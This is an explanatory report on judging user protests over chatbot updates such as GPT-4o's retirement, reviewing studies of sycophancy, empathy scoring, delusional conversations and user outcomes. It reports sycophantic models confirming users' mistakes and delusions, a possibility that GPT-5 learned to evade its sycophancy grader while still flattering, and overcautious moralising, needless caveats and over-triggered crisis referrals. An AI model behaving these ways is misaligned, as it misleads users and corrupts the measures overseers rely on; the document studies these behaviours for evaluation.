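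People who posted under #keep4o were more persistent. In Wu's data, their activity first peaked in August 2025, rose again when OpenAI changed how GPT-4o worked, and was highest around the model's retirement the following February. OpenAI also gave them new reasons to be angry when it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and when a member of its technical staff later wrote of the model, "I hope it dies soon." Posting declined gradually after the retirement but had not stopped by the end of March.

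A fall in complaints is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. Users may have adapted, as the disruption explanation predicts, or they may have rebuilt what they had lost. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes users who write behavioural instructions to preserve a companion through model updates. Others may have cancelled, given up or complained elsewhere. Rahimzadeh and colleagues covered only two forums, both dedicated to OpenAI, so they would have missed complaints made elsewhere.

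OpenAI also kept changing the product, so Naito limited the study to 48 hours, arguing that later posts would mix reactions to several unlabelled versions of GPT-5. A staged withdrawal would have the same problem unless the developer kept the new model unchanged throughout the withdrawal.

### Who is missing from the posts

The hashtag #keep4o is a demand, so it selects people who agree with it, and people who liked GPT-5 had no reason to use it. The most committed supporters also post repeatedly. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten original posts each over the eight months. There were only 6,270 of these accounts, while even the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users at retirement, 100,000, is about 16 times as large.

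More than one user in sixteen may have minded, since many people who lose something they value never post about it, and those who confided in a chatbot may be especially reluctant to say so under their own name. De Freitas told Boles that he expected people on Reddit to react more extremely than average, but that average users would be affected too. Nobody can work out the size of either group from the posts.

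Comparing posts before and after a change does not remove this bias, because the change can affect who posts. Suppose a forum normally gets 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative. After an update, the regulars post as before, but 19 angry newcomers post once each. Now 39 of 119 posts are negative, so the share has risen from 20% to 33% although none of the regulars has changed their mind. The Replika forums went from 93 posts a day to 374 after the update, so newcomers or unusually active regulars could account for much of the rise there.

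Even an unrepresentative group can be right about a fault. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, negative posts about its models rose by 6.4 points, and complaints of declining performance grew most. Rahimzadeh and colleagues traced part of the increase to a bug that Anthropic acknowledged affected the model from 28 to 31 August, and part to new weekly usage limits. Some users insisted that the decline continued after the fix. Checking that claim would have required separate evidence.

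### Whether attachment discredits a complaint

Users who call a chatbot a friend or a husband can mourn it and still notice that its replacement works better, so a developer has reason not to ignore their complaints. In the experiment on improved companions, some participants imagined one that could talk to thousands more people at once but was also in love with over 600 of them. They mourned more than participants whose companion had only become better at language, and rated the technical improvement slightly lower, at 77 out of 100 compared with 83. Their hurt may have affected the rating, which is some reason for caution about their judgement, although the two groups were judging different improvements. But a score of 77 still means that they recognised the new version as more capable.

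Ignoring attached users would also discard much of the evidence about lost work. In Lai's sample, 93 of the 192 posts about depending on GPT-4o as a tool also expressed attachment. In Wu's sample, 63% of the posts that valued personal support and a shared history also cited trust or a continuing relationship. Someone who has spent a year writing a novel with a chatbot is more likely to be fond of it and to notice when it loses track of the plot.

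Attachment also doesn't identify the people who miss being flattered. The woman with the coffee cart might feel no attachment to her chatbot and still call the new version negative and unhelpful because it mentioned her wages. Another user might be devoted to a companion that regularly tells him he is wrong. A developer who filtered out attached users would discard his complaint and keep hers.

Strong attachment doesn't show that the old model was good for someone. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion called Lucian. She is working with a human therapist to cut the time she spends with Lucian from fifteen hours a day to eight.

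Broader evidence supports the same caution. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from a year before they first mentioned the app to a year after. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers compared similar users to isolate the app's effect, but they could not assign people to use it at random, so some may have turned to Replika because their lives were already getting worse.

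A developer can handle most of this by assessing each claim in a post separately. When a user writes that GPT-4o saved them from depression, the developer should take the fear of losing it seriously but look for other evidence of the benefit. One writer on Reddit said GPT-4o had given sharp critiques of their fiction and noticed symbolism and irony without prompting, while GPT-5 invented details and pretended to have read a story it hadn't. Another said GPT-5's replies had no soul. OpenAI could not easily test the second complaint, but it could test the first by giving both models the same story and checking their critiques against the text.

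## Running the same conversations on the old and new models

A developer can check many of the claims in protest posts by sending the same messages to both models and scoring the replies. It needs a separate score for each quality, because a single score would mix real harm with lost flattery. It also needs several replies to each message, since a chatbot rarely answers the same way twice.

For the coffee-cart message, the developer might collect fifty replies from each model and count how many mention the missing wage, how many share the woman's excitement and how many call her plan sound. If the new model mentions the wage less often, its answers are weaker. If it still mentions the wage but no longer shares her excitement, its replies are colder. If only the praise has gone, she has lost just flattery. The method is quick enough to use before a release, but it can't measure disruption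 or lost choice, because no user takes part.

### Testing for lost empathy

Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back said newer models had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* using 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages written by a clinical psychologist. Eight dealt with mental health, including panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The other six were typical of companion apps, such as a lonely retiree's daily chat.

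They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini, for a total of 2,100 replies. EmpathyC, an automated judge that uses a language model, gave each reply six scores from 1 to 10. The table shows the averages for three of these scores. The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the models were alike.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Probability |
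|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |

Empathy hardly differed between the old and new models, but the newer ones were better at noticing danger and more inclined to give advice that, under the rubric, only professionals should give. Some individual scripts showed much larger gaps than the averages. In one where a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on its second and third replies and missed the danger in two of the five runs, while GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

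Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, so people remembered its occasional brilliant replies, and that users felt cared for when it told them to see a doctor. They did not test either idea on users. The first has little support in their data, because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63).

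The study makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had much more empathy by this judge's definition. Within the 95% margin of error, GPT-4o could lead GPT-5-mini by only about 0.13 points. But the result may not apply to the protest, for several reasons.

GPT-5-mini did not replace GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, lists a larger model, gpt-5-main, as GPT-4o's successor. The mini model in OpenAI's API is a reasoning model descended from o4-mini. Keeman and Keeman call GPT-5-mini the default for free users, but according to the card, users were switched to mini versions only after they reached a usage limit. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it was offering users GPT-5.2.

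Keeman and Keeman also gave every model a system prompt telling it to be supportive and warm, so a model that is cold by default but friendly on request would do well. But ChatGPT's users had complained about how the newer models behaved without such a prompt.

The rubric may also miss what people meant by empathy. Replies score well if they are attuned to the user's feelings, validate them and reflect them back. Humour and playfulness are not scored, and the scripts could not test whether a chatbot remembered a conversation from last month. The rubric doesn't measure sycophancy either, and since validation counts towards empathy, a reply that endorsed a mistaken belief might even score higher. If GPT-5-mini flattered less but read feelings better, the two changes could cancel out in the empathy score.

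False alarms don't get a separate score either. A model that offered a crisis line to everyone who sounded sad might score well on crisis detection while annoying most of them. Subscribers described a similar problem with the rerouting of emotional conversations.

### How far to trust an automated judge

EmpathyC belongs to Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. Keeman and Keeman disclose this. They say they are now comparing EmpathyC's marks with human experts' marks, but no expert graded the replies in this study. An independent automated judge would share some of EmpathyC's weaknesses. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features of a reply, particularly apologies, changed automated judges' safety preferences by up to 98%.

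*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI models and people judge empathy. Volunteers rated three answers to each question: an empathetic one, an unempathetic one with similar content, and a short neutral one. They used the rating scale very differently from one another, but they tended to agree on which of two answers to the same question showed more empathy. GPT-4o picked the same answer as people in 78% of pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%. Both models were less reliable when the difference in empathy was subtle.

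A judge that scores each reply out of ten uses the kind of score people agree on least. All three of Keeman and Keeman's models had a median empathy score of 9, which leaves little room for a better reply to score higher. A developer would probably learn more by showing the judge both models' replies to the same message, in random order and without the models' names, and asking which is warmer and which contains unearned praise.

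The developer should also test the judge on replies with known faults. If the judge gives the flattering and cold answers about the coffee cart the same mark for warmth, the developer should not use it to decide whether a new model is cold.

Human graders are not always right, though. To measure factual errors in GPT-5, OpenAI used an automated grader that agreed with people about 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the automated grader tended to catch more of the real errors. It is easier to check which grader is right about a date or a drug dose than about warmth, because much of what the developer wants to measure about warmth is the user's impression.

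### Delusional conversations in ChatGPT itself

Keeman and Keeman used the models through the API, which leaves out ChatGPT's instructions, filters and routing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both through the API and in ChatGPT, and found that this difference can change the results a great deal.

The test began with 14 opening messages. Some were about vaccine or UFO conspiracies, some suggested mania or psychosis, and some explored pseudoscience. Kimi K2, a language model, played the user for twenty turns. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back. Two of the assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. Each instance counted for one to three points, depending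 on its strength.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point per reply for sycophancy, equivalent to a mild instance in almost every reply or a severe one in almost every third, and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning of the conversation and GPT-5 more as the conversation got worse.

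GPT-4o's harmful score was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5's was somewhat lower through the API. An API test alone would therefore have put GPT-4o's score at around six times GPT-5's, instead of three times. GPT-4o also referred people to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, so Keeman and Keeman may have underestimated how well it handled crises in ChatGPT.

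Part of this difference may have come from GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025, when OpenAI was already rerouting sensitive messages in ChatGPT. If they tested ChatGPT around the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it found that some replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely fixed them by updating the Claude app's system prompt. A developer should test the whole chatbot, including its system prompt, as well as the model alone. Otherwise, it may blame the model for a fault in the system prompt or miss the fault entirely.

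The same model name can also refer to different versions. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with an earlier benchmark that had used the same opening messages in mid-August. In August, the model sold as GPT-5's chat version showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by October the proportions had reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model may explain the change, since by the company's own count the new version gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies to people in distress. An October test therefore can't show how the model behaved when users protested in August, so a developer has to keep a frozen copy of each version, along with its system prompt.

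Kirgis and colleagues ran only 14 conversations for each model in each setting. The two human graders' scores for individual behaviours were only moderately correlated, at 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. However, the main results held with each grader's scores, so GPT-5's lead did not depend on GPT-5 grading its own replies.

Their method also differs from Keeman and Keeman's in how the user's messages are produced, which affects what each study can show. Scripted users send both models exactly the same messages, whatever the models reply. A simulated user reacts to each reply, so a little early flattery can make the rest of the conversation much worse. This is more realistic, but after the first message the two models are no longer responding to the same conversation. A developer could use scripts to measure the initial difference between the models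 and simulations to see how it grows.

### How much flattery GPT-5 removed

OpenAI measured sycophancy on two kinds of conversation. One was a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and were chosen because they might draw out a bad reply. On this set, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, where lower is better. The reported fall from 14.5% to under 6% comes from these two scores. The slower reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040.

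OpenAI also randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

The results on the fixed messages may understate GPT-5's sycophancy, because OpenAI had also scored replies for sycophancy during GPT-5's training and rewarded the model for doing well. If the test used a similar score, GPT-5 had in effect been trained to do well on it. The model may have learned to avoid the phrases the grader detects while still agreeing too readily in other ways.

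The A/B test is stronger evidence, since it covered whatever users talked about. But OpenAI called its results preliminary and published only the relative reductions. A 75% reduction could mean that sycophantic replies fell from one in five to one in twenty, or from one in a hundred to one in four hundred. Users would be far more likely to notice the first drop.

Other people's tests also found less flattery in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. In Surge AI's blind test, evaluators flagged GPT-5 as sycophantic 78% less often. Kirgis and colleagues found more flattery in GPT-5 than either of these tests did, but they had chosen conversations likely to provoke it.

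People who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 therefore almost certainly lost some flattery. That doesn't establish why they protested, because the same update changed many other things. A blind comparison between GPT-5 and a warmer but equally frank version could help settle why, but it isn't clear that a developer could make one.

### Whether warmth can survive without flattery

Five models made more mistakes after Ibrahim and colleagues retrained them to be warmer, which suggests that a developer can't make a model's tone kinder without affecting its accuracy. The training data came from 1,617 real conversations in a public collection, and the test questions covered trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

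The warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Yet on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, only the smallest model did noticeably worse, and only on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests could release a warmer model without realising that it was less reliable, particularly for people who were upset.

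Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute that warmth was to blame. Extra training on long, chatty conversations can make a model worse at short factual questions whatever the tone. To separate the two effects, they retrained three small models on conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warmer ones. On the three factual tests that both studies used, accuracy fell by about six points on average with either set of replies, so warmth caused no further drop overall.

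Ibrahim and colleagues had used their cold rewrites to rule out this possibility, and found no comparable damage. The results may differ because the studies used different models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used only models with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and any retraining may easily damage models of that size. Ibrahim and colleagues trained larger models, including GPT-4o, on the cold rewrites.

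Both controls have flaws. A cold rewrite is also more direct, which may help a model answer factual questions and so hide some of the damage retraining does. The other study's original replies came from a 2023 collection, so they may have been worse than the warm rewrites in ways unrelated to tone.

The newer study provides weaker evidence against the older one on flattery itself. Its sycophancy test asked the models to choose between a sycophantic answer and an honest one. The three models chose the honest answer only 4–6% of the time before any retraining, so making them warmer could hardly lower that rate.

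Another experiment by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues gives some support to the original worry. They built a smaller set of training examples that matched the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was seeking agreement and warm for emotional support. They then measured how often each model stayed honest under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treated as true.

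| Model | Before retraining | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Constant warmth was associated with less honesty in all three models, and varying the tone did better each time. Part of the advantage probably came from the firm replies, which gave the models examples of disagreeing with someone. This suggests teaching a model when to be warm and when to hold its ground, instead of making every sentence friendlier.

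Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, used a related approach to address another problem, which is that training a model to be warm can make it easier to talk into harmful answers. Their training conversations paired disagreeable users with an assistant that stayed warm and calmed things down. Most collections of friendly chat contain few such examples, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn to be kind without giving in.

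The link between agreeableness and sycophancy also differs from model to model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open models. The agreeable persona made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B much more sycophantic than the disagreeable one did, but it had less effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It had no effect on some other models or made them less sycophantic, so a developer can't assume that a tone that was safe in its last model will be safe in the next.

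All these experiments added warmth and looked for flattery. A developer facing a protest has usually reduced flattery instead, and *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tested how that affects warmth. It used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity along a pattern associated with a trait while the model is writing. Turning sycophancy down also made the replies much less warm. Turning warmth up at the same time did not make up for this, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two patterns.

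That could explain how a developer trying to remove flattery might end up with a cold chatbot. The loss of warmth may still be avoidable, since steering is less precise than retraining, and OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy when it made GPT-5 friendlier.

### Checking for coldness in newer models

Cutting flattery may also remove warmth, so a developer needs to measure both. Anthropic now tests for what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of these responses. A sycophancy score alone would not have revealed that increase. Users who call Sonnet 5 more negative than its predecessor may have noticed a real change.

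OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than recent predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats. The model also does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of whether it discourages emotional reliance in teenagers. So at least by OpenAI's measures, a model can become less preachy without becoming more likely to encourage dependence.

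Results from test conversations do not always match results from real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes long conversations between new ChatGPT models and simulated users designed to be difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant it was replacing, but a live trial showed no increase in undesirable replies. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or such conversations may have been too rare in the trial for a difference to show. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate.

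A developer can get closer to real use by replaying past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply and labelled the results automatically. During a protest, a developer could replay the kinds of conversation that users say have got worse and see what the new model would have told them.

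However, the old model wrote the earlier replies in a replayed conversation. If it called a business plan brilliant for twenty turns, the new model might continue in the same way, as the Claude models often did in Anthropic's version of this test. In a fresh conversation, the new model might have questioned the plan at the start. Replays can therefore make a franker model look more flattering than new users would find it, but they show fairly well what happens when someone returns to an old chat after the model changes.

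## Experiments on accuracy, judgement and finished work

Replaying a conversation with a new model shows a developer what the model would have written, but not what the user would have done with it. A user who protests that the new model is worse may be doing better work with it, or doing the same work but enjoying it less. Researchers have tested this by giving people assistants that flatter to different degrees, then measuring how people rate the assistants and how well people perform with them.

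In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) built four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini by changing only the system prompt. The "objective" persona had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong. The baseline had no persona instructions.

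All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. Naveed and Fain then asked them questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%.

In the first of two randomised studies, 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline.

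In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback and revised it themselves. Another AI model marked the first and final drafts out of five without knowing which persona had given the feedback.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Words added to the draft | Average gain in mark | Final mark compared with baseline, adjusted for first draft |
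|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 | – |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 6.7 | 0.32 | +0.04 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

The final marks did not differ significantly. Users of the objective persona improved more than users of the hard-sycophantic persona, but this advantage disappeared once Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts.

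A developer who chose between these personas by their ratings would have rejected the most reliable one. Choosing by accuracy under pressure, however, would have given the email writers a less likeable assistant without measurably improving their emails. The results would have supported those writers if they had complained that the new version was ruder and no more useful.

Reliability probably made little difference because the emails rarely tested it. The personas differed most when a user insisted on something false, and few people emailing about the wrong headphones have reason to do that. The study also can't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer, since Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks.

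The study also cannot show why people disliked the objective persona. Its prompt included instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep answers brief, while the sycophantic prompts included instructions to be warm. Participants may have disliked the lack of agreement, the lack of warmth or both.

### How small a difference the email study could detect

"No significant difference" can mean that two assistants are equally useful or that the study was too small to tell them apart. The 95% confidence interval for the objective persona's effect on the final mark, compared with the baseline, runs from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better. Feedback raised marks by an average of only 0.30 points across all personas, so the objective persona could have an advantage worth about 60% of that gain or a disadvantage worth about 40% of it.

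Judging by the width of that interval, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22 points, nearly three-quarters of the average gain, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To detect a difference of 0.1 points as reliably, Naveed and Fain would have needed about 940 people. The loss of approval was much easier to detect because it was so large.

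Almost two-thirds of the writers rated their English as advanced, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy for some of them. More participants would not help if the task left the better assistant nothing to improve. A developer who wants to know whether flattery damages people's work has to choose tasks in which those people are likely to make mistakes.

### Mistakes that users don't notice

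*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used such a task and found a large effect with only 24 people. The participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each had to repair two programs that make predictions from data, using a different chatbot for each program. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, and the students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each one.

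Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on what the student had misunderstood, but one also had instructions to validate the student's beliefs. Bo and colleagues scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty original and 100% meant as good as a version with every planted error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a score not significantly better than leaving the program unchanged.

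The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. The sycophantic chatbot confirmed more of the mistakes, so students using it spent more of their time following useless advice.

Yet the 24 participants rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 17 noticed no difference related to sycophancy. One student who did badly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Users who blame themselves for a failure are unlikely to complain to the developer.

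Another student told the less sycophantic chatbot that a program wasn't overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern). The chatbot correctly disagreed. The student ignored the correction, still believed at the end that the chatbot was wrong, and gave it a low mark for reliability. A complaint from this student would have looked like a report of weaker answers.

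Students did say that their programs had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, although the difference was only just significant. A developer that has to rely on a survey should therefore ask people how their work turned out as well as what they thought of the chatbot.

A normal model update would probably have a smaller effect, because the less sycophantic chatbot corrected mistakes with help from notes based on the answer key, which no product has. Bo and colleagues also asked the students to write down their theories before they started, because in trial runs the two chatbots had responded similarly to open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". The result therefore applies best to users who arrive with a theory.

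Users' mistakes can also spread into a chatbot's replies without any special instructions to the chatbot. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people make their own rankings in a survival exercise and then finalise them with an AI assistant. When a person's errors appeared in the assistant's replies, both the advice and the final ranking were worse. Training people to write better prompts made the assistant less likely to copy a wrong ranking directly, but did not stop the errors from spreading.

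A chatbot can also mislead someone without telling them anything false. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each round, participants stated their guess and received another sequence that obeyed the rule. 8-10-12 would fit the go-up-by-two guess, while 2-8-14 would refute it.

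When the chatbot showed random even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with only 5.9% with GPT-5.1's default behaviour. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person can be misled. If the chatbot picks examples because they fit the guess, they will fit whether the guess is right or wrong, so they are no evidence for it. A person who assumes the examples are independent of the guess will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

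When GPT-5.1 was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% of users found the rule, slightly more than with the default. The harm seems to have come from the examples the chatbot chose, so a developer could remove every compliment without fixing the problem.

### Quarrels and politics

Much of the advice people seek from chatbots has no right answer, unlike programs and number puzzles. Cheng and colleagues partly solved this problem by using quarrels from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person posting to be in the wrong. In two of their experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves as that person and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

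| Experiment | Belief in being right, with the flattering AI | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received the franker advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who were flattered. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

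The experiment that varied tone provides the comparison missing from Naveed and Fain's study. Its replies were either warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and each kind could flatter or disagree. Tone had no significant effect on people's judgement of the quarrel, their ratings of the reply's quality or their willingness to return, but flattery affected all three. At least in this setting, people responded to the agreement and not the warmth. But a single reply about an imaginary quarrel can't show how much warmth matters to someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year.

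The live chats are closer to real use but harder to interpret. The frank chatbot disapproved of the user's actions, but Cheng and colleagues had no independent verdict on who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and if so, the frank chatbot gave them the worse advice. The study also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

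*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the standard model, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

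*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so the experiment does not show that the ordinary model polarised its users. More moderate opinions are also not necessarily more accurate.

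The last experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Chatbots supported or challenged people's views, some with facts and some without. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Similarly, in the number puzzle, a biased choice of examples caused the harm and extra praise added none. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by giving users both sides of the evidence, and lose less goodwill than if it also removed all praise.

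The developer should still expect complaints, because people considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. When users accuse a new model of bias, the developer should check whether the model presents the evidence unfairly or has merely stopped presenting only the users' side.

### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Most of these experiments compared one chatbot with another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also included people who had no chatbot, and its results are more favourable to ordinary, somewhat flattering AI. Its 1,500 participants were given a selection from 30 decisions, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing a sum with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided.

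The ordinary AI was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, chatting with it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version brought people's choices together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the AI to polarise people's choices.

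The chatbot probably helped because it gave people useful information along with the flattery. A user who says GPT-4o improved their decisions may therefore be right, but might decide even better with a franker model. The developer has to compare the old model with the new one, because almost any competent chatbot may look good compared with no help. The decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied were also calmer and more clearly defined than a quarrel with a sister.

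They also found that people considered the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Together with the ratings in Naveed and Fain's study, this suggests that users' liking for flattery levels off at about the amount typical models already provide, so a developer would gain little by adding more but would lose approval by removing some. That could help explain why users complained about both the April and August 2025 changes to ChatGPT, though not why the April version did well in OpenAI's A/B test.

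### What a developer could count

A developer could run similar experiments by randomly assigning people to its old or new model and scoring the work they produce.

The simplest measure is the number of errors people catch. The developer can plant mistakes in a spreadsheet, a program or a plan, as Bo and colleagues did, and count how many remain when the user declares the work finished. It should count the mistakes users brought separately from the ones the model introduced. If more of the users' own mistakes remain with the old model, its agreeableness may have been hiding them. If the new model introduces more mistakes, its answers are weaker.

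It also helps to record what people do with the advice. Bo and colleagues coded each stretch of work by whether the student followed bad advice, ignored good advice or relied on the chatbot appropriately. A flattering model should lead people to follow more bad advice. An over-corrected one may give good advice in a way that makes people ignore it, which a test of the replies alone would not detect.

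Developers can learn from counting the work people have to redo after they thought it was finished, such as code that fails in use or an email so unclear that the customer writes back. Revisions during the conversation are a poor substitute, because an increase could mean that the model is finding real faults or that it is raising trivial ones. Users of the objective persona added more words to their emails than users of the soft-sycophantic persona, but their emails were no better.

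For personal and financial decisions, the nearest equivalent is to ask people weeks later whether they regret what they did. The developer should ask everyone it assigned to each model, because people who volunteer an account are likely to have had unusually good or bad results. The answers will still miss slow changes, which may not feel like the result of any decision. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found lower satisfaction with real-life company over three weeks.

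### When lower satisfaction should worry a developer

A fall in satisfaction is most worrying on tasks where users can judge the result themselves, such as routine emails, formatting or code that either runs or doesn't. Users need a model that resists false claims less on these tasks, so greater reliability may not make up for a worse experience. If experienced programmers say the new model's code takes longer to fix, the developer should assume something is wrong until its own tests show otherwise.

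The same fall in satisfaction is weaker evidence of harm when people can't easily see their mistakes. Novices, people describing a quarrel from one side and people testing a favourite theory may like a model less because it has started to help them. Before changing the model, the developer should check whether these users' results have improved, since it can't assume that they have. It should also find out whether dissatisfied users have stopped taking advice, because correct warnings don't help users who ignore them.

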